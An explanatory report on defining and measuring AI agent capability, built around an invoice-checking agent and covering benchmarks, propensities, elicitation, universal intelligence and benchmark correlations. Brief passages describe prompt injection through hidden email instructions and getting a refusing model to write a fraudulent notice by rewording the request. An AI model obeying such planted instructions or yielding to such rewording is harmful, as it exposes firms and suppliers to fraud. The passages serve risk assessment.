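# What a useful measure of AI agent capability should satisfy

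## What a capability framework is for

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. In most current agents, a language model, a program trained to predict text, chooses the actions. Before a firm gives an agent access to its email or code, someone has to judge what the agent can do. The usual evidence is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A capability framework is broader than a benchmark because it combines a definition of capability with scales for expressing it, tests for placing an agent on those scales, and rules for acting on the result. Whether a score of 80 per cent is reassuring or alarming depends on the decision it will be used to make.

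### The invoice agent

Suppose a firm buys parts from several hundred suppliers. Its AI agent reads the suppliers' e-mails, picks out the invoices, checks each one against the firm's order and delivery records, and prepares a payment for every invoice that matches. The agent can write back to a supplier to ask for a missing order number, but it cannot release money. Prepared payments wait in a queue until a clerk approves them.

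The work is dull, but the agent has three abilities that are dangerous together: it can read private records, including suppliers' bank details, read text written by strangers, and send messages outside the firm. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) warn against this combination, known in computer security as the "lethal trifecta", in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that obeys them can send the private records to the stranger. An invoice fraudster may not need the leaked records, because a polite note announcing a supplier's new bank account could be enough.

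### The basic terms

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that it persists among the companies that sell agents. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's stricter definition requires language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The invoice agent meets OpenAI's definition, but it meets Anthropic's only if the model itself decides which record to open next. A fixed script that calls a model to read each e-mail would not qualify under Anthropic's definition. Two teams can therefore publish results about "agents" after testing quite different kinds of systems.

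One approach is to treat agency as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and derived four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They then profiled systems as different as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a Waymo driverless car. They argue that such profiles are needed because regulators who hold different agents to one standard will put needless barriers in front of some and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

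Hyland and colleagues use a broad working definition of an agent as a process that draws on observations, internal states, computation and resources to select and take actions in pursuit of goals. The definition includes humans, but it still works here because it lists what an engineer could limit. A component is a functional part of an agent that someone can limit separately, such as its perception, memory, planning or action. A bound here is a deliberate limit on an agent's information, architecture, resources or affordances, though Hyland and colleagues also count limits that nobody chose, such as a pocket calculator's inability to prove theorems. Bounds can be hard, like a permission system or a cap on computing time, or soft, like a penalty during training for actions with large side effects.

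A capability is what an agent can achieve on a stated family of tasks, with stated resources and under stated conditions. A claim about it should be specific enough to test, such as "It catches wrong totals on English-language invoices, given one minute of computing for each and no human help", rather than "It can check invoices". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", because several incompatible explanations of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs.

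A propensity is what an agent tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. When an invoice is four euros over the order, the agent may be perfectly able to spot the difference and still tend to wave it through. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. Write $\theta$ for the agent's level and $b$ for the difficulty of a task. For a capability, the chance of success is

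$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the agent does well, and $A$ scales the curve's peak to 1. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so an agent can go wrong by being too timid or too reckless. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so on this account a capability is a propensity that an agent cannot have too much of.

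The same team found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports that the gain appeared with one propensity in particular, the tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge, and on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the text. So propensities seem to matter for prediction when the task offers a temptation, as an invoice with no order number tempts an agent to answer without the necessary knowledge.

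An affordance is an action open to the agent through its tools, permissions and surroundings. The model inside the invoice agent may know how to operate a bank's website, but it can't do so without a login. In a web summary of their paper, Hyland and colleagues write that "capability cannot be assessed independently of affordance". In their view, a powerful planner may be acceptable if it has no authority to act, while a weak agent may be dangerous if it has too many permissions.

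### What a benchmark leaves out

A benchmark score measures performance on one mix of tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that it therefore does not show which ability produced the successes and is a poor guide to performance on other tasks. An agent might score well on scanned English invoices because it reads well or because it is good at arithmetic. Knowing which would help a firm predict how well the agent will handle invoices in Polish.

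The score also depends on the set-up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, break an evaluation down into the capability under test, the task, the system, the inputs, the judging of outputs, the metric and the analysis. They count the settings, extra tools and computing budget as part of the system's operating context, so a score obtained with a different budget is a claim about a different system. Their scheme helps readers see what a published evaluation has left out, but they describe it as descriptive rather than normative, and it contains no rule for which result should stop a deployment. A framework in the fuller sense needs such a rule, which will depend on the decision being made.

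### Four decisions

Suppose the firm worries about the e-mail with the false bank account and wants to restrict part of the agent. It could make the agent take account numbers only from the firm's own records, remove its right to send mail, or limit how many steps ahead it plans. To choose between these, the firm needs to know which component the harmful act depends on, how much limiting that component would reduce the danger, how much legitimate invoice-checking the limit would prevent, and whether the agent could compensate by using other resources. Hyland and colleagues list the last question among their open problems. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether an engineer can limit planning depth without the agent compensating in this way.

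A firm deploying the agent needs to know how it will do on the firm's own invoices, with the firm's own permissions, over months. That includes both its average success and the worst it could do. Hyland and colleagues express both as levels on several dimensions, such as knowledge and reasoning. The task profile is the set of levels the job requires, and the safety boundary is the set of levels above which unsafe behaviour becomes possible in that setting. A suitable agent reaches the task profile and stays within the safety boundary.

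European rules already push developers of large models to consider more than capability. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice obliges them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. When they look for further risks, they must also examine a model's propensities and affordances.

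Then the firm wants to combine the invoice agent with others, say one that negotiates prices and one that manages cash. Each has passed its own tests, but the firm now needs to know what the agents can do together, which separate tests don't show. If a supplier deceived the negotiating agent, it might tell the invoice agent that a price rise had been agreed, and the invoice agent would then correctly match a fraudulent invoice to a corrupted order. Hyland and colleagues point out that every component can satisfy its own contract while the system as a whole breaks the rule that mattered, unless someone has shown that the local guarantees together ensure the system follows that rule.

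The fourth decision, whether to pause development at a limit, falls to the companies that train the models. It became a pressing question in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss, which developers measure on text held back from training, before the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

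In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic. As he describes the proposal, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. He welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The companies need a figure that means the same thing in rival laboratories, that they can obtain before anyone has built an invoice agent or any other product on the model, and that remains reliable when a company has a strong incentive to appear just below the limit. The firm with the invoices can use a rough measure as long as its clerk checks every payment, but a pause has no comparable safeguard.

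### The requirements of 2026

Hyland and colleagues start from the first and third of these problems, restricting agents and combining them. They want engineers to build large systems out of many deliberately limited agents, but they found no theory that would tell an engineer which limits to impose. Bounded optimality concerns the best program an agent can run on its architecture, and resource rationality concerns the trade-off between good decisions and the resources used to reach them. Both theories explain why a limited agent may sensibly settle for less, but they don't show which limit yields which capability profile, meaning the agent's levels on several dimensions, reported separately. Engineering methods are of little help either, because engineers who prune a network or train a small model to imitate a large one usually want to save resources and keep every capability they can.

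Their chess example shows how much the missing theory matters. One program stores positions it has met, each with the move that worked best. Another uses a fixed engine to play out possible continuations before it moves. The stored table improves when it has more past games to learn from, which don't help the engine. More thinking time improves the engine's play but not the table's, so a regulator who capped computing time for both programs would weaken only the engine.

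In an appendix they list six things that a useful framework "might satisfy":

- Component-specificity: limits on different components, such as memory and planning, have separate entries.
- Task-relativity: the effect of a limit depends on the task, so that a short memory may be harmless for one invoice and ruinous for a year's accounts.
- Compositionality: from the limits on single agents, people can predict what the agents will be able to do when they interact.
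- Efficient measurability: each limit corresponds to a quantity that testers can estimate cheaply before deployment and monitor during use.
- Realisability: each limit has a place in the existing development process, anywhere from pretraining to tool permissions, where an engineer can impose it.
- Metacognitive awareness: the system holds knowledge of how its parts are limited, when the limits make them unreliable, and what to do then.

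This wish list comes from a position paper, and no experiment in the paper tests it. One item, metacognitive awareness, is a demand on the agents, because a tester can measure an agent that has no notion of its own limits. The other five concern the framework itself. They fit the paper's purpose closely, since most of them help with restricting an agent or combining several. They are less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, and hardly useful to a company deciding whether to pause.

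### An older list

Nineteen years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had drawn up a list for a different purpose, which was to measure the intelligence of any machine. They compared eleven tests and definitions, from the Turing test to their own, on twelve properties. A measure should be valid (it captures intelligence rather than something related), informative (it gives an absolute value for comparing agents), and wide in range, from very low levels of intelligence to superhuman ones. It should also be general enough to apply to a fly or a learning algorithm, dynamic (it takes learning into account), unbiased between cultures and species, and fundamental, so that new technology does not force a revision. The remaining five properties are formal, objective, fully defined, universal (it does not take humans as the standard) and practical. They acknowledge that their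 own definition, a weighted sum of an agent's performance over all computable environments, does badly on practicality because nobody can compute it exactly.

The two lists overlap at "practical" and "efficient measurability" but differ almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence, while Hyland and colleagues make them their whole subject. Legg and Hutter also disregard how an agent works internally, and would give a high score to a gigantic table of stored answers if it performed well across many environments. That is reasonable for ranking machines, but it is no use to someone deciding whether to cut an agent's memory or its thinking time, who has to know whether the agent looks up its answers or computes them.

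The four decisions require three things that are not separate entries in the 2026 list. One is predictive validity, the degree to which a measure forecasts outcomes that were not used to build it. Compositionality involves prediction, but only of what agents do together. Legg and Hutter say that a good intelligence test for people should predict later success at school, but they don't include predictive power among their twelve properties of a test for machines. If the invoice agent's test score does not forecast its errors in March, the firm has no reason to use the score.

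Upper limits are also missing. A test records what the agent did with the prompts and tools the testers gave it, but a safety decision depends on the most the agent could do if someone tried harder to draw out its abilities. Legg and Hutter's "wide range" concerns the range of ability a measure can cover, which doesn't guarantee that a test captures the agent's best performance.

The last requirement is resistance to gaming. Hyland and colleagues worry about manipulation of the messages agents exchange and the reputations they build, but not about manipulation of the measure itself. Legg and Hutter explained the danger by analogy with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all. They advised keeping the definition strong and accepting that every test will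 fall short of it. But a firm, a regulator or a laboratory under a pause agreement has to act on the test result, which gives anyone who wants a particular result a reason to game the test.

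## What it means for an agent to have a capability

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) concludes that a capability is a stable pattern across many similar items, and that a single failed item is only an observation. Suppose an agent that checks invoices catches a wrong total on Monday and misses one on Tuesday. Neither result settles whether it can check totals. According to the paper, a failure like Tuesday's could come from a passing instability in the text the model generated, an ambiguous question, or a marking program that misread the answer.

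*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates ability from luck with two thresholds. Let $P(q)$ be the chance that a model solves problem $q$ within a fixed computing budget. If $P(q)$ is below some tiny number $\epsilon$, the problem is out of reach for practical purposes. If $P(q)$ is at least $\delta$, the model solves the problem reliably. If $P(q)$ is between the two thresholds, the model sometimes solves the problem, so one success is very weak evidence of ability.

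The choice of $\delta$ should depend on the stakes. A firm might accept an agent that catches 95 of every 100 wrong totals, because a clerk looks at every payment. But the firm would not call the agent incapable of leaking suppliers' bank details if it sent them to strangers 5 times in 100.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score across a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and remains so after minor rephrasing. An agent would fail this test if it caught incorrect totals when told to "check the sum" but not when told to "verify the sum".

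Even a high average score can mislead. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) contrasts performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how a system did on a test, with capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to infer the ability that produced the result. A performance-oriented report gives the same score to a system that solves 80 per cent of easy mazes and one that solves 80 per cent of hard mazes. A capability-oriented report would instead give the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which shouldn't change when the tester swaps in harder mazes. This kind of report is more useful but much harder to produce, because the tester has to know what makes one maze harder than another.

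### Succeeding if it tried

Reliable success on a test is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a capability. An agent that saw the test invoices and their answers during training can score perfectly from memory, while an agent that refuses to answer scores zero even if it is able to do the task. The conditional analysis of Harding and Sharadin, which Burden cites as broadly matching the capability-oriented view, addresses both problems by treating a model as able to do a task when it would reliably succeed if it were trying. More precisely, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which, reliably over a range of questions, its output is a success whenever aiming at the task is the best explanation of that output.

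To apply that definition, someone first has to decide what counts as success. "Checking an invoice" might mean comparing totals, or it might include noticing that the bank account has changed, and a model can have one ability without the other. A benchmark uses one interpretation of the task. If the firm's real invoices differ from those in the benchmark, the score is evidence about a related ability rather than the one the firm needs.

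The phrase "some background conditions" covers the prompt, the method of sampling the model's answers and the software around the model. One favourable set-up is enough for a model to count as having a capability, just as a person who can't read in the dark can still read. A fair comparison of two models' abilities may therefore need a different prompt for each, because a shared prompt may suit one of them better.

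Without the "if" clause, a tester could find a prompt that contains the answers, have the model copy them out, and credit it with the ability to check invoices. The clause excludes this case because copying best explains the output.

### What trying means for a model

In this analysis, saying that a model is trying to do a task means that assuming it aims at the task best predicts its outputs. The model doesn't need a will or an inner intention. Testers can check the claim by changing the input. If the model is aiming at the task, its output should change when they alter something that matters to the task and stay the same when they alter something that doesn't.

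Suppose an agent marks an invoice for €1,240 and an order for €1,240 as a match. To test whether it is comparing the totals, the tester changes the order to €1,420, and the agent should now report a mismatch. The tester then restores the order and rewords the instruction, and the answer should again be "match". An agent that always answers "match" fails at the first change. An agent that answers at random will sooner or later fail at the second, and an agent reciting a memorised answer will keep giving it after the figures change. An agent that compares the totals but regularly gets the last digit wrong still counts as trying, because trying is judged separately from succeeding.

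The full procedure is to run many questions under several set-ups, discard the answers that were not attempts, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set-up. If testers discard 95 of 100 answers, the remaining five are weak evidence.

The step of throwing out non-attempts is also the easiest part of the analysis to abuse. A developer could dismiss failures as non-attempts to raise a score, or dismiss successes the same way to make a dangerous ability look absent. Before seeing the results, testers therefore have to decide how they will tell whether the agent was trying. Even then, the test may not work for translation, where nearly every change to the wording matters and there may be no irrelevant change to make. Two explanations can also predict the same outputs on every invoice anyone tests, and then only examining the model's internals could distinguish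 them.

### Hard cases

Lucky successes are the easiest to tell apart from capability, because repeating the test exposes them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No", so by the thirteenth round any sensible player answers "Yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in that round. A dim player who never noticed the pattern says "No" and survives through "dumb luck". Similarly, an agent that tosses a coin between "match" and "mismatch" has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five invoices right, but only about a one in a million chance of getting twenty right. An agent that has memorised the answers, however, will pass every repetition until the figures change.

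A refusal is harder to interpret. Suppose the model declines to write a letter giving a false bank account for a supplier. On the conditional analysis, a refusal is not an attempt, so it is no evidence that the model lacks the ability. Training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries, and a clever prompt can often get it to try anyway. Safety testers therefore put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out an agent's best performance.

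But suppose refusal training were so thorough that no prompt ever led the model to attempt a fraudulent letter. The model might still write a good one if it tried, but nobody could get the letter, so it seems wrong to say the model can write it. Philosophers address the parallel problem with people by requiring that the agent can take some other action that would bring about the result. For example, the model might agree to write "a sample notice for our accounts department", which would serve the fraudster just as well. If there is no such action, the model no longer has the ability. This requirement is sound in principle but of limited use in practice, because no tester can try every route. A firm or regulator should therefore treat a refused ability as present until there is strong evidence against it.

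Whether an agent that is missing a tool has a capability depends on what counts as part of the system. A model that knows how to operate a bank's website but has no login still has the general ability, even though the agent as the firm has deployed it does not. A firm assessing its current deployment needs to know what the agent can do without the login, while a manager considering granting one needs to know about the model's general ability. A sensible convention is to treat whatever stays fixed across all the tests as part of the system and whatever varies as a condition. A firm that never changes its agent's permissions can then count them as part of the agent.

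Some abilities appear only after a little extra training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through explicit training. Light retraining blurs this distinction. Strictly, retraining produces a different model, so the new model's success is not the old one's. But if an hour of training is enough, where the original training took months, most of the ability was probably there already. The amount of computing needed to bring an ability out could measure how deeply it was hidden. Abilities that need retraining hardly matter to a firm that rents a model it cannot retrain, but they matter a great deal to a developer about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. So a claim about capability should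 state how much further training it allows for.

The last case is a success that a human helped with. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns language models that also process images, breaks a task into steps and identifies each step's prerequisites. Testers then set the prerequisites themselves and measure

$$\mathrm{Cap}(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a)),$$

the chance that the model gets step $X$ right when they put its prerequisites in state $a$. They can supply nothing, which gives the model's "natural" capability; the correct prerequisites, which gives its "intrinsic" capability; or false ones, which gives its "resilience".

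To match an invoice, the agent first has to read the order number from a scan. Suppose it matches 60 of 100 invoices unaided, 95 when a clerk types in the right order number, and 20 when someone gives it a wrong one. The 95 measures its ability to match invoices once it has the right number, so a firm that plans to do without the clerk should expect 60. The 20 shows that the agent relies heavily on what others tell it, which a fraudster could exploit. If the clerk had typed in the final answer, the agent would have had no step left to perform.

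### When "capability" means a permission

Computer-security engineers use "capability" in a different sense. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a value in a program that grants access to something, such as a file, a network connection or another program. Only code that holds the value has that access. In the paper's system, agents write their actions as programs, and a compiler rejects any program that uses a capability it has not declared.

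In this report's terms, such a capability is a permission, and it gives the agent an affordance. An agent can have a capability in either sense without having it in the other. The invoice agent may hold the value that lets it write to the payment queue and still be very bad at matching invoices. It may also be expert at operating bank websites but hold nothing that lets it reach one. When a vendor says that its agent has "limited capabilities", a buyer should ask which sense the vendor means, because a limit on permissions lasts only until someone grants more.

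### The same memory limit on different tasks

The hard cases all turn on something that a bare "can" leaves unsaid: which tools, how much retraining, whose help. It is clearer to put these things into the notation. Burden writes $R(\pi, \mu)$ for the result that system $\pi$ produces on task instance $\mu$, such as one particular maze, and $p_M$ for how often each instance of task $M$ comes up. Adding the resources $r$ and the conditions $c$ gives

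$$C(\pi, M, r, c) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p_M}\big[R(\pi, \mu \mid r, c)\big],$$

the average result of agent $\pi$ on task family $M$ with those resources and under those conditions. The average is only the simplest summary, and for a dangerous task the firm would care more about the worst case. In these terms, the conditional analysis takes the best result over all the conditions a tester allows and counts only the attempts.

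The notation shows that no single entry has a fixed effect. Suppose the firm clears the agent's memory after every invoice. This limit doesn't reduce the agent's ability to check one invoice against one order, because the agent still has all the information it needs.

Suppose the same agent handles a €10,000 order that the supplier bills in instalments. Over six months, four invoices arrive for €3,000 each, all citing the right order number. Each is smaller than the order, so an agent that treats every invoice as the first one prepares four payments, and the firm pays €12,000. The clerk, who also sees the payments one at a time, may not notice. If the firm lets the agent read the payment history, the same memory limit becomes harmless again. On some tasks, the limit even protects the firm. If a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to use a new account "from now on", an agent that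 forgets each email won't apply the instruction to the next invoice.

Hyland and colleagues include task-relativity in their list of desired properties and build it into their definition of a bounded agent. An agent is bounded with respect to a family of goals and environments, and the size of the bound is its optimality gap, which is how far it falls short of an ideal agent with unlimited resources. A narrow agent may therefore be close to optimal on a small set of goals and poor on everything else.

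Capability is relative to a task, but the task can be defined too narrowly. If every invoice under every condition is its own task, a capability claim only repeats a test result and can't be used to predict how the agent will handle the next invoice. The task family has to be broad enough to include untested cases, and the claim has to state what makes some of them harder than others. The claim that an agent "matches invoices of up to forty lines" is still relative to a task, but the firm can use it to predict how the agent will handle an invoice it has never seen.

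### Averaging over every possible task

Legg and Hutter took the opposite course. Instead of choosing a task family, they averaged over every task a computer could set. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ contains every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have equal weight. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of description, so simple environments dominate the sum.

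*Universal Intelligence* defends this weighting by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An intelligent agent should prefer the simple rule, so the measure should, on average, reward agents that do.

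The results make sense for ranking general intelligence but are strange for almost any other purpose. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that tabulates which action has produced the most reward after each observation scores higher. The invoice agent would presumably do about as badly as Deep Blue. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the problem with AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises universal intelligence. AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's driving software starts with a great deal of that knowledge but would do worse than AIXI at nearly everything else.

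No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter planned to look for a practical test that approximates the score.

A deeper problem is that $K$ depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. The shortest program for an environment may be longer on one machine than on another. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But $K$ appears in an exponent, so a ten-bit decrease multiplies an environment's weight by 1,024.

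Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores, using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. Suppose AIXI is built for one reference machine, and an environment gives no reward after AIXI's first move but gives the maximum reward forever after any other first move. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, some other reference machine gives this environment a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ and all other environments a combined weight of $\varepsilon$. By that machine's measure, AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, and any agent that opens with a different move scores at least $1 - \varepsilon$. They also proved that for every computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts it within $\varepsilon$ of the top score. That machine gives a large weight to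 an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as the agent departs from the favoured behaviour.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, and a natural one might behave better, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". A 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another failed because the ranking it needed does not exist. Another option is to admit only machines that can imitate an agreed standard machine with a short program. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the restriction may not exclude much. In one of Leike and Hutter's constructions, AIXI follows an arbitrary rule of behaviour as long as it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, and the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

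*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects an earlier step in the argument, the appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for the weighting at all. Either way, the attempt to escape task-relativity fails, because choosing a reference machine is also choosing which tasks count. It just makes that choice much less visible than writing down a task family does.

### Measures of learning and of regret

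A formal definition of a loose everyday word cannot be simply right or wrong. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes this point from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who judged such definitions by their similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Universal intelligence is exact and, for a formula, simple, but it is less fruitful for someone making a decision about an agent.

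François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a rival that belongs to the family Chen calls "learning efficiency". Chollet's complaint about skill as a measure was that developers can buy it. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become excellent at any one task without being able to learn the next. He therefore measured how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skill. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and training histories, the core of the formula is

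$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Two invoice agents may both match 98 invoices in 100, one after seeing 50 examples and the other after 50,000. If they began with the same knowledge, Chollet's measure puts the first far ahead. The difference matters to a firm that keeps taking on suppliers with unfamiliar forms, and to anyone worried about how quickly an agent could pick up a skill its testers never looked for, but not to a firm whose invoices never change. The measure is relative to a stated range of tasks, so its scope is more explicit than that of universal intelligence. It is no easier to calculate, because Chollet also defines its main quantities using the lengths of shortest programs.

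A more recent approach sets a standard of competence and asks what follows from meeting it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a general agent by its regret, the gap between how well it does and how well the best possible agent would do. For every goal $g$ up to a given depth $n$, where depth counts the sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in sequence, the agent must satisfy

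$$P(\text{agent achieves } g) \ge (1 - \delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } g).$$

"Read the invoice, then find the order, then queue the payment" would be a goal of depth three. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Measuring against the best possible agent is fairer than measuring raw success, because no agent can match an invoice to an order that the firm has lost.

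Richens and colleagues proved that any agent meeting such a standard over a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof applies however the agent was built or trained, and it provides a method for extracting the model from the agent's choices. An agent needs a more accurate model to achieve lower regret or deeper goals. So an agent that can achieve many multi-step goals in a firm's payment system must have enough information to simulate that system, presumably including the parts useful for fraud. This definition of capability therefore supports a conclusion about what the agent must know, which a test score does not.

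However, the theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and the invoice agent cannot see whether the person writing to it is really the supplier. The standard also applies to every goal in the set, and no tester can check them one by one.

### Proving that a measure meets its requirements

Legg and Hutter argued in prose that universal intelligence has the properties they wanted. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues stated three requirements for a measure and proved that theirs satisfies all of them. They measure how much a goal helps an observer predict a system's behaviour, which is close to "trying" in the conditional analysis.

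Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To score it, one first writes down the goal as a utility function $U$, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success a mouse could have, one then finds the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. Call this set of behaviours $\Pi_U$. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in the set, less the accuracy of guessing at random:

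$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

$D$ stands for each decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ for what the agent observes before making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ for the number of options. The best prediction for this mouse is "towards the cheese, with probability 0.8", which has an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

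First, the score should not depend on the units of utility. Valuing the cheese at 2 instead of 1, and its loss at −2 instead of −1, does not change the mouse, so it should not change the score. A simpler method that MacDermott and colleagues considered fails this requirement because doubling the utilities makes the same mouse look more goal-directed. Their own measure meets it because it searches over all levels of success and finds the same best prediction on either scale.

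They also required the score to be lowest for random behaviour and highest for behaviour that is uniquely optimal. They proved that the minimum is zero and the maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of options. Finally, no system should count as pursuing something it cannot affect. If the invoice agent's choices do not affect the exchange rate, its score for the goal of raising the rate must be zero, even if its payments happen to track the rate.

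Proofs of this kind rule out whole classes of error that examples might miss, but they cover only the requirements on the list. The same measure gives the full 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would mark such a mouse as negatively goal-directed, but they left the measure unsigned for simplicity. A high score therefore shows that a goal explains the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent achieves it. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so an agent that makes a hundred choices can outscore one that makes a single perfect choice. A tester comparing the invoice agent with the mouse would first have to decide how to correct for that.

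## Whether one number can describe an agent's capability

Universal intelligence gives each agent a single score, and so does the average on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks AI models by benchmark results. A single number is easy to compare, plot over time and write into a rule. But using one to describe capability requires a strong assumption that someone who knows the number can estimate how well an agent will do at any task, such as reading invoices or finding bugs. There is more evidence for this assumption than one might expect.

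### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A benchmark therefore typically predicts the ranking on a different kind of benchmark nearly as well as it predicts the ranking on another of its own kind.

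Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, known as the first component, and gives the share of all the variation that it accounts for. If $K$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, and each has the same spread of scores, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

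If ten benchmarks all have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the first principal component accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in their standardized scores. A large first component therefore only reflects high correlations and doesn't explain them.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed 77 models that had been pretrained but had not gone through later stages of training, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three for about 97 per cent. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

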